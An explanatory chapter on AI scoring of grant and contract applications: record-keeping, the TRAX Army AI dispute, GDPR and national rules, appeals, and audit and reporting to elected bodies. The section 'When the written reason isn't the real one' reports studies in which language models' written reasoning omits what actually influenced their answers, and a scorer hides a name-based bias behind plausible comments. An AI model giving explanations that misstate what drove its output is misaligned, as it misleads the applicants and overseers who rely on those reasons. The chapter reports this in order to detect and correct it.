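If the funder that rejected 7,000 applications and fully reviewed 3,000 makes 600 awards of £50,000, it spends £30 million and funds one in five of the applications it reviewed. To cover 70 wrongful rejections, it would need a reserve of 70 × 0.2 × £50,000, or £700,000. To cover 180, it would need £1.8 million, or 6% of the budget. These sums assume that wrongly rejected applications would have won as often as the reviewed ones. The reserve could need to be larger, because the wrongly rejected applications were good enough to pass review. A cautious funder would set aside £1.8 million, then give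 whatever is left after its checks to the next applications in the ranking.

Many public bodies have to spend their money by the end of the financial year, which may come before the checks finish. When the funder asks the elected body for the grant money, it should also ask for permission to carry the reserve over. If someone finds an error after the reserve is gone, the funder can still let the affected applicants go straight to full review in the next call.

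## Records, reasons and appeals

The funder checks for patterns across thousands of applications, but a rejected applicant has a single decision letter and wants to know what went wrong. According to ERR News, Mari Moora told the Estonian Research Council, in relation to the Estonian trial, that human experts answer personally for their assessments and risk their reputations if they act improperly. She asked how an appeal body could establish whether anyone had made an error of judgement if an AI's output influenced the decision. That depends largely on which records the funder has kept.

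### The case record

A case record is the set of files that lets an outsider reconstruct how one application got its result. The scorer's stored inputs and outputs are only part of it, because people also see, change and approve scores.

| What to keep | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| The application and attachments, with the text the model received | Did the scorer miss something the applicant sent? |
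| The rubric version and exact instructions | Did the scorer use the published criteria? |
| The model version and settings | Can staff rerun the score? |
| Every run, including failed and discarded ones | Did anyone choose the score they wanted? |
| The evidence quoted for each criterion | Does the application support the mark? |
| Who opened the AI's output, and when | Could it have influenced a reviewer? |
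| Each human change, with the old score and the reason | Who altered the result, and why? |
| The name of the responsible official | Who must defend the decision? |

Discarded runs matter because a model can give the same application different scores. Suppose an application has a 40% chance of clearing the cut-off on any one run. An officer who can run it five times and keep the best score has a 92% chance of getting it through (1 − 0.6⁵). An officer who wants to reject it has a 99% chance of getting at least one failing score in five runs (1 − 0.4⁵). The funder should fix the number of runs before the call opens and keep the results of all of them.

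Officials shouldn't be able to change the record unnoticed. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from each file, and any later edit to the file produces a different code. If the funder gives the codes to an outside auditor on the day of the decision, the auditor can detect later changes without storing the applications. The funder should keep the files until the last deadline for appeals, lawsuits and audits has passed.

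Some tools don't keep the records needed to check what they did. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, discusses a planned US procurement tool that would highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks in bids, but whose "generated report data is not saved". The firm asks how a losing bidder could then test what the tool had done. Running it again wouldn't reliably show what officials saw, since the second report could differ from the first.

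Too little explanation can undo a decision even without AI. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a case in which the US Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the technical evaluation didn't explain enough for judges to review it. Having an AI write more explanation can create what an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation calls a "documentation paradox". AI tools readily produce the detailed narratives and ratings that procurement law generally requires, so officials can end up with a full file even if they have treated the model's judgement as their own. An agency can better show human thought with the parts of the record that are hardest to generate afterwards, such as a reviewer's score from before the AI's was visible or a correction with a page reference.

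### TRAX and the Army's AI "test"

A US contract dispute from 2026 shows why the record should include who saw the AI's output. The Army chose Southwest Range Services for a contract worth about $450 million to run support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and a rival bidder, TRAX International, objected. Procurement differs from grantmaking, but here too officials compared competing proposals against published criteria.

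TRAX first filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests about federal contracts. GAO denied it in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026). GAO accepted that the Army had wrongly assigned TRAX a weakness, but called this a "harmless error" that had not affected TRAX's chance of winning. TRAX then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), TRAX alleged that an AI had hallucinated several times and made TRAX's bid look weaker than the winner's.

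Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) quotes the complaint, which calls the mistaken weakness "a classic AI hallucination", with made-up references to TRAX's proposal. The Army said the official who chose the winner had not used AI. TRAX replied that this official had simply adopted an evaluation board's findings, and that the Army "refused to say" whether the board had used AI.

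The Army had asked an analyst to test an AI platform called FAST TRACK for possible use in future competitions, and the analyst ran it on three live proposals. According to the National Law Review, the government at first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of the three resulting reports and had found it "not useable". Later declarations showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range Services had gone to the contracting officer and two board members. The government still argued that the reports did not belong in the administrative record, the documents a court uses to review an agency's decision.

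The court disagreed, in a decision that it reissued publicly on 22 September 2026. It gave three reasons:

- The reports assessed the competing proposals themselves, so they were relevant to the Army's choice.
- The analyst had probably produced them while the evaluation was still going on. The government said that the evaluations were already final, but one AI report overlapped with the board's final text in a way that made this unlikely.
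- Decision-makers had seen them. The whole board had met to look at one report, and whether its members found it reliable had "no bearing on whether it was considered".

An official considers a report if they have it in front of them before they decide, and relies on it if it helps to shape the decision. An access log can establish that the official considered the report, but hardly that they relied on it, because reliance happens in the official's mind. If agencies had to disclose only what they relied on, the officials whose conduct was in question would decide what the court could see.

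The completed record showed that several passages in the board's evaluation of the third bidder matched that bidder's AI report almost sentence for sentence. TRAX still lost. The board's evaluations of TRAX and the winner overlapped very little with the AI reports, and TRAX could not trace any error to the AI. National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* quotes the court's conclusion that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance. The court also refused to treat possible AI use as a reason to give the Army's findings less deference.

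The source of the mistaken weakness remains unclear. TRAX complained that the Army never explained it, and a careless human evaluator could have made the mistake. With a log of who wrote each finding and what they based it on, the source could have been traced quickly. The court evidently wasn't satisfied with the government's account either, because on 5 October it ordered more information about the government's declarations.

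The ruling doesn't give bidders a general right to every AI document or require agencies to keep every AI analysis. It comes from a trial-level court applying federal contract law, so a grant funder in another country can treat it only as a warning. The warning is useful because many funders will want to try a scorer on live applications and call it a test. Under the court's reasoning, calling it a test makes no difference once someone involved in the decision has seen the results.

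A funder can keep a live test separate from its decisions by giving the AI output only to people with no role in the call and logging every attempt to open it. If a reviewer sees a score by accident, the log goes into that application's case record. The Estonian council tested on projects that experts had already evaluated, so the AI assessments can't have influenced the original decisions. They could still influence later ones if the same researchers reapply and reviewers have read the assessments.

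### What applicants can demand

In the EU, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise such decisions with safeguards.

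The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved, makes it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

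Using a scorer for triage could meet the same test. If officers confirm 2,970 of 3,000 proposed rejections, a court might well conclude that the scorer made the decision. It would be much harder to argue that a flag settles the outcome at "la Caixa", where readers sent 46 of 122 flagged proposals back to full review in 2025. The judges set no threshold percentage, and no EU court appears to have applied their ruling to a grant competition.

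The SCHUFA ruling left open how much explanation a person can demand, as Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. The CJEU took up that question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Under the judgment, handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A funder should therefore not sign a contract that lets its supplier refuse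 all disclosure.

These rights protect people, not companies, so a sole trader has them but a limited company doesn't. A researcher who applies for a personal fellowship probably has them too, because the decision affects their career and the file is about them. In its 2017 *Nowak* judgment, the same court treated a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments as personal data, and a proposal with its marks looks similar. The lead scientist's rights are less certain when a university is the applicant.

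The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The decision-maker must give the person affected information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British funder could therefore lawfully automate some rejections that a German funder could not, but it would need a working appeal route from the start.

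France has had some of the broadest rules on government algorithms since its Digital Republic Act of 2016. In *AI Use by the US Government*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders call the act "arguably" the international gold standard and describe its duties to notify the people affected, open the algorithms to public records requests and allow appeals to a human reviewer. The notice duty covers decisions based on an algorithm even when an official makes the final choice. If an affected person asks, the authority must also explain how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and how it weighted them in that person's case. A funder that scores applications with an LLM can disclose the rubric's weights, but nobody can list the model's internal weights in a form that would help an applicant.

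Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Departments must assess a system's likely impact, and the required safeguards increase with the impact level. These safeguards include notice, an explanation and information on how to challenge the decision.

The EU AI Act adds little for most competitive grants. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for "essential public assistance benefits and services". Emergency housing support would fit, but a physics grant or an export subsidy for a firm would not. A fellowship that amounts to a job offer could fall under the separate entry on recruitment. The duties for listed systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law in force since July moved them to 2 December 2027. The Act's own right to an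 explanation also applies only to decisions that use listed systems.

| Applicant | GDPR Article 22 | French notice | Canadian directive | AI Act's high-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household seeking essential support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Researcher seeking a personal fellowship | Probably | Yes | Yes, from a federal department | Usually not |
| University seeking a project grant | Not the university | Probably | Probably | No |
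| Limited company | No | Probably | Yes | No |

US federal purchasing has no rule specific to AI in evaluations, but the official who picks the winner must exercise independent judgement. The lawyer Ira Rushing told Federal News Network that a poorly documented human review would look arbitrary, which is what anyone challenging the award has to prove. Another lawyer, Alan Chvotkin, wants agencies to say in the call for bids whether they will use AI and for what, because using it to check compliance is different from using it to evaluate proposals.

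A funder whose applicants include both people and companies should give them all the same rights. Otherwise a baker who trades under her own name could demand an explanation that an incorporated bakery could not. Running two procedures would also probably cost more than answering the extra requests from companies.

### When the written reason isn't the real one

An LLM can always supply a reason for a score, but that reason may not be what produced the score. If the instructions ask for the score first and the explanation second, the explanation can't have affected the score. Asking for reasons first helps, but the model can still leave out something that influenced the score.

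In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Longer explanations did not guarantee disclosure, since reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

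Planted hints are an artificial test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and justified each answer. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of inconsistency in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning in 0.04%. The low rate for Claude doesn't conflict with its result on planted hints, since a model can be consistent and still not mention what influenced it. Both studies used models that suppliers have since replaced, and facts about rivers are easier than judgements about merit, so a funder can't take either rate as an estimate for its own scorer.

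The tests of prestige show a risk for grants. When GPT-4o-mini marked down a paper because of the university named on it, an author reading its comments would have had little chance of discovering that, because the comments could have cited a real weakness that the model had not penalized in papers from Harvard.

Tying each reason to a quotation at least lets people check whether the application justifies the mark. It still doesn't reveal why the model gave that mark. To find out, staff can change one fact and rescore. The residents of Mill Lane got 2 out of 5 for feasibility because their flood barriers had no price, supplier or plan for upkeep. Suppose they ask for an explanation, and the council scores four versions of their application ten times each:

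| Version | Average feasibility score |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 2.1 |
| With a price added | 2.2 |
| With an upkeep plan added | 3.3 |
| With "Mill Lane Residents" changed to "Mill Lane Estates Ltd" | 3.0 |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/10), or about 0.22. The missing upkeep plan clearly lowered the score. The missing price had no measurable effect, though it was one of the stated reasons. The applicant's name also affected the score but did not appear in the written explanation. The council would have to correct the score and check those of other residents' groups.

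The second and third rows would show Mill Lane how a change would have altered the result, which is the kind of information the EU court described. Adding a paragraph also makes the application longer, which could itself affect the score, so staff should add an irrelevant paragraph of the same length to another copy. Two missing items may change the score only if both are added. Detecting a shift as small as 0.1 with the same confidence takes about 200 runs of each version. Staff can run the full test for appeals and a random sample of other cases, and put only the quoted evidence in ordinary letters.

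Officials must still give reasons for their decisions when they use AI. The official who signs the letter should read the evidence and adopt or rewrite each reason, because the funder is responsible for the reasons it gives. A US court refused to let the government blame ChatGPT for the cancelled humanities grants. If the official can't explain a mark without quoting the model's assessment, another reader should assess the application.

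### A fresh reader

Existing appeal routes are often designed for applications that experts have already judged. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, gives applicants 30 days to request a review, but the review covers only the evaluation procedure, not the proposal's merits. This limit is defensible when three experts have read the proposal. If an AI scorer rejected it and an officer only glanced at the result, the same limit would mean that no person ever judged its merits.

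The grounds for appeal should depend on how much human review the application has already had. An applicant rejected at triage should get a full human reading on request, without having to prove an error. An applicant rejected after full review should have to identify a mistake, such as an unread attachment or a misapplied criterion.

The procedure could run like this:

1. The decision letter states what the AI did, gives the score and evidence for each criterion, and names the official. The applicant can download the case record, without other applicants' material or reviewers' names.
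2. The applicant has 20 working days to appeal, on a one-page form and at no charge. New evidence doesn't count, except to show that the funder lost or misread something.
3. A reader who had no part in the call scores the original application under the same rubric. The reader sees neither the AI's score nor the first decision, and the pile includes some applications that passed.
4. A second official compares the new score with the record and decides within another 20 working days. A successful triage appeal sends the application to full review.
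5. The applicant receives written reasons from a person, and the funder pays any resulting award from its reserve.

Suppose 700 of 7,000 rejected applicants appeal, and the funder has their applications reread along with 100 that passed. At 45 minutes each, the 800 readings take 600 hours. Since reviewers often disagree, an appeal gives a weak application another chance to pass by luck. If the fresh readers wrongly pass one weak application in ten, about 70 will go to full review. This wastes some of the reviewers' time, but those applications still have to compete for awards.

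Staff should record the cause of every successful appeal. If the converter lost a spreadsheet, they search for every other applicant affected, as they would after a halt. If the rubric was ambiguous, the officials responsible for it clarify it for the next call. If the scorer scored clear evidence wrongly, staff can use half of these cases to improve its instructions and add the other half to the fixed test set.

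### Why few appeals prove little

A low appeal rate does not prove that applicants accept the system, though funders like to cite it as proof. Applicants may not know that an AI was involved, or may fear annoying a funder they will need again. A village group may have nobody left to fill in the form. The fall in appeals after Portugal automated its home-energy checks is therefore hard to interpret, and the earlier and later claims also differed in other ways.

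Suppose 70 of the 7,000 rejections were wrong, and those applicants are no more likely to appeal than anyone else. If a tenth of all rejected applicants appeal, the funder receives 700 appeals and should uphold about seven. The other 63 or so wrongly rejected applicants would never learn of the mistake. Upholding only 1% of appeals would still make the funder's decisions look excellent, and they would look even better if nobody appealed.

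Appeals also give a distorted picture of which applicants are wrongly rejected. Suppose 35 wrongful rejections hit universities and 35 hit volunteer groups, and 20% of the universities appeal but only 4% of the volunteer groups do. The funder would find about seven errors affecting universities and one or two affecting volunteer groups. If it then adjusted the scorer to match its successful appeals, it would mostly fix errors affecting applicants with a grants office. Random samples of rejections don't depend on anyone complaining, so the funder should use them to estimate how many errors there are and whom they affect. It should use appeals to correct individual cases and learn about faults it hadn't thought to look for.

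## Reporting to elected bodies, auditors and the public

Appeals can correct individual applicants' results, but the elected body that approved the funding also needs a report after each call for applications on whether its priorities decided who received the money. The rubric alone can't show this, because a scorer or panel may apply it differently from the way members understood it.

### A report councillors could use

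Suppose the county council's £3 million for rural firms that cut emissions drew 400 applications and paid for 60 awards of £50,000. The council had set weights of 50% for emissions, 30% for feasibility and 20% for local benefit. The grants office's report, with invented numbers, might begin like this:

| | Winners | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for emissions | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Average score for feasibility | 4.0 | 3.1 |
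| Average score for local benefit | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Firms in remote villages | 12 | 138 |
| Firms elsewhere | 48 | 202 |

The report would also cover mistakes. Reviewers changed 24 of the scorer's recommendations, and fresh readers agreed with 15 of those changes. Staff fully reviewed a random 60 of the 120 applications rejected at triage and found two that should have passed, which suggests that triage wrongly rejected about four in all, and very probably fewer than ten.

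Councillors should ask about local benefit, since winners scored barely higher on it than losers. Only 8% of firms in remote villages won, compared with 19% elsewhere. This may be because remote firms proposed smaller cuts in emissions. Staff can measure how much each priority mattered by changing its weight, recalculating the weighted sum from the stored scores, and counting the awards that would go to a different firm.

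| Weights for emissions, feasibility and local benefit | Awards that change, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20, with the scorer run a second time | 5 |
| 62.5, 37.5, 0 (local benefit dropped) | 6 |
| 0, 60, 40 (emissions dropped) | 23 |
| 30, 30, 40 | 15 |

The first row shows how much change to expect from chance. Dropping local benefit changes only one more award than that, so local benefit had almost no effect despite carrying a fifth of the weight. Emissions clearly did affect the result. The council could raise the weight on local benefit, or ask why the scorer gives nearly every firm a 3 for it.

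Rerunning the scoring with different weights uses the same applications, so it can't show which firms would have applied if those weights had been published. Officials could also pick alternative weights that make the scheme look good, so councillors should choose them before the call closes. The auditor should keep the list of firms that would have won from councillors, because a councillor who knows that a 40% weight would have funded a firm in her ward has a bad reason to vote for that weight. A high score for emissions is only a prediction, so a year later the office should also report the emissions cuts that winners' fuel bills confirm.

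If a funder does not report how applications scored, outsiders have to guess from whatever it publishes. In October 2026 the US Transportation Department announced 297 road-safety awards worth more than $1 billion. Streetsblog USA's *Trump's Latest 'Safe Streets' Grants Leave Out Bike Lanes and Road Diets* (2026) reports that 95 of the projects, with a third of the money, mainly concerned care after a crash, and that no project description contained the words "bicycle" or "bike". The site, which campaigns for safer streets, concludes that the post-crash projects fail the statute's test of whether a project is likely to reduce deaths and serious injuries. That goes beyond its evidence, since getting blood to crash victims sooner can prevent deaths. The winners' descriptions also do not show what the losers proposed. With scores by criterion for both groups, Congress could see whether the department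 had passed over strong bids for bike lanes or received very few.

### What governments already disclose

US agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. OMB, the White House budget office, combined the lists for 2025 into an inventory of 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at 70%, apparently because they started from different totals for 2024. Changes in reporting inflate the growth. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, largely because it began to include research it had previously left out.

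OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies its stricter duties only to "high-impact" uses, of which agencies reported 445. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect, for example on an organisation's access to critical government resources. Before using such a tool, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the tool, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. The agency must stop using a tool that doesn't comply.

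Grant applicants would benefit from all of this, but a scorer might not qualify as high-impact. A triage tool that removes a third of applications is arguably a principal basis for those rejections, while a model that supplies one score in four probably isn't. Under the memorandum, a tool can count as high-impact even when a person makes the final decision, but each agency classifies its own tools. Agencies decided that 110 uses in categories OMB presumes to be high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many of the agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's rules, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover any grant scorer whose output a reviewer sees.

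Hiring is a close parallel. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. Yet FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency now thinks tools that support the evaluation of applicants are probably not high-impact. A grants office could make the same argument about tools that support the scoring of applications.

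The inventory reveals some politically sensitive tools. It confirms that part of the health department uses AI to find grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. But Schneier and Sanders point out that its descriptions are typically one sentence long, and that the department did not class this use as high-impact. A member of Congress could learn from the inventory that the tool exists, but would have to ask the department how it defines a conflict and how often the tool is wrong.

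Agencies leave much of the inventory blank, even for high-impact uses. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unsigned website that tallies the entries, counts only 16 systems with an appeal process and finds that roughly seven in ten agencies left each safeguard blank. A blank doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing, and some of these tools were not yet in use. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some had complied, some had reclassified tools and a few had apparently missed the deadline. NASA's only high-impact tool still lacked its independent review, which the memorandum says must be done by someone at the same agency who did not help develop the tool.

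OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain commercial products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. These products can include ordinary chatbots. If an official pastes grant descriptions into ChatGPT, as Justin Fox did with the humanities grants, the list might therefore have no separate entry for that use.

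An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies for now, and agencies need not reissue older documents. M-25-21 therefore seems to remain in force, with agencies' duties largely unchanged. Anyone who searches next year's inventory only for "AI" may miss most of the entries.

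Canada requires departments to publish the impact assessments they carry out under its directive on automated decisions. Schneier and Sanders note that the process includes consulting certain stakeholders from the start, and that Canada added a public register of AI uses in 2025. They would also require a public comment period and a substantive reply before any sensitive use.

British central departments must publish an algorithmic transparency record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The record covers the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight. In 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 records by January of that year.

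All three systems describe tools, and none requires a funder to report what happened in a particular call for applications. A grants office could therefore complete every form without telling its elected body whether local benefit affected any award.

### Two tools missing from the inventories

Neil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior adviser on AI, told a conference in October that the department uses AI to vet the lead scientists on shortlisted research proposals. The AI looks for ties to Chinese Communist Party leaders or Russian oligarchs, including through chains of investment funds. According to The Vanguard USA, the trade publication Nextgov reported his remarks and noted that the tool was not in the department's latest inventory. Chaudhry did not name the supplier or say how many grants the department had checked.

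He said that the checks don't rely on skin colour or nationality. That may be true, but outsiders can't test it because nobody has published the tool's error rates. In *Research Security* (2026), a report on similar checks, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, said that agencies should assess their safeguards against discrimination. University representatives told Military Times that AI-assisted checks have led to false conclusions about research with China before (*After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*, 2026). A scientist who loses a grant because the tool confused two people with the same name might never learn that AI was involved.

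The other tool checks spending after an award. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) pays grantees about $77 billion a year, and its acting finance chief, Irving Dennis, wants AI to collect the invoice or contract behind every payment they make to a supplier. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* found no matching entry in the inventories. A HUD source said staff were updating the list. None of the dozens of housing organisations FedScoop contacted knew about the tool, although HUD planned to launch it by the end of that month.

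HUD may not have broken any rule by leaving out the entry. Agencies only have to update their inventories once a year, and M-25-21 exempts small, short pilots from the safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. HUD's pilot covered ten grantees. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the full version "pretty clearly a high-impact tool". If he is right, it would need the safeguards from the day it launches.

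The tool could also affect policy. Dennis gave the example of one grantee paying $1 a foot for lumber while another pays $10, and suggested that the difference meant there was an inefficiency. Someone who works in non-profit housing told FedScoop that such comparisons disadvantage organisations taking on more difficult projects. Congress might reasonably want to decide how much a difficult project may cost before the software starts flagging high costs.

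Senators learned about the pilot because Dennis mentioned it at his nomination hearing. Before the committee voted, he admitted in written answers to Senator Elizabeth Warren that HUD had not finalised its procedures. Legislators can't rely on learning about tools this way, because few tools are connected to a nominee who needs their votes. An elected body could instead forbid a funder to use any scoring or checking tool, even in a pilot, until the tool's entry is public.

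### Who should audit, and with what access

A national audit office is the best choice to check the funder's report because it works for the legislature and can compare several funders. But it can examine only a few programmes a year, and usually does so after the money has been paid out. An inspector general works inside one department and can examine a scorer while a call is open. The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) leaves the inspector general outside its chain of command to protect the office's independence. But a president can dismiss an inspector general, and a department can withhold a report. In 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not requested enough staff to check disclosures on more than 27,000 research awards. The Pentagon responded to the shortage with automated vetting. Journalists obtained the findings through a records request,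 according to Military Times.

Outside researchers are more likely to find a bias that nobody in government has thought to look for, but they usually have no right of access. The elected body could have the audit office repeat the weight calculations after every call and invite researchers to run deeper tests every few years.

Auditors need every case record, including those of rejected applicants, and the law should require the funder to keep them. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that US agencies need not preserve everything an AI produces, so auditors there can't assume that these records will exist. Auditors also need to run their own test cases, because old records can't show how the scorer would have treated someone who never applied.

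By submitting applications and comparing the results, an auditor can detect most scoring faults without seeing the model's internal weights. M-25-21 suggests this method when an agency has no access to the code. Suppliers guard the weights more closely than anything else, and OMB's purchasing guidance of December 2025 tells agencies not to demand them, according to Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*. The auditor does need a contract that lets someone other than the funder run the model and publish the results.

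Confidential applications are a harder problem because they contain unpublished ideas and candid reviews. Thelwall and colleagues ran their experiment inside UKRI's closed system and published only overall results, which proved a workable solution. But they tested only fairly small models on incomplete proposals. An audit done this way should use the actual scorer and the full applications. The funder may check the findings for confidential details before publication, but it shouldn't be able to block conclusions it dislikes or admit only friendly researchers.

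### Easier to steer and easier to inspect

A minister can influence the scores from a central AI system by changing one line of its prompt, without persuading any review panel. But an auditor can find that line, restore the old wording, rescore the same applications and count the awards that change, a test that isn't possible when a minister has spoken privately to a panel chair.

An AI scorer gives a minister control over how grant applications are scored as soon as it is in use, but auditors can't check the scoring until someone gives them the files. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the US Office of Management and Budget, has suggested using AI to keep federal management in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent", and the office is already working on a tool to check grants. If Congress can't read the instructions for such a tool, the tool will make grants easier to steer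 without making them easier to inspect.

Publishing the scoring criteria and their weights before a call for applications opens does the most to prevent hidden favouritism. A minister can still choose weights that favour some applicants, but opponents can see them and object before the call opens. An auditor can then compare the AI system's prompt with the published criteria.

Someone outside the ministry also needs the power to suspend the AI scorer. Under M-25-21, the agency's own chief AI officer oversees compliance and can waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An audit office would have less reason to be lenient. Opponents of a programme might misuse a suspension to block its grants, so the money should stay available and human reviewers should take over while the scorer is stopped. The suspension could lapse after 60 days unless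 the elected body confirms it.

According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, OMB's December 2025 guidance requires suppliers to document how they tested their models for accuracy and bias, and expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it. The executive therefore decides whether this safeguard continues. An elected body should instead make the duty to keep records permanent and let the permission to use an AI scorer lapse after, say, three funding calls.

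Members could vote on whether to renew the scorer after receiving the auditor's report. A government with a secure majority would probably win that vote whatever the report found, so a minority of members, perhaps a third, should be able to order an audit or a rerun of the scoring with weights they choose. The expiry date matters more where no party has a majority, because the scorer lapses unless the minister wins a vote to renew it.
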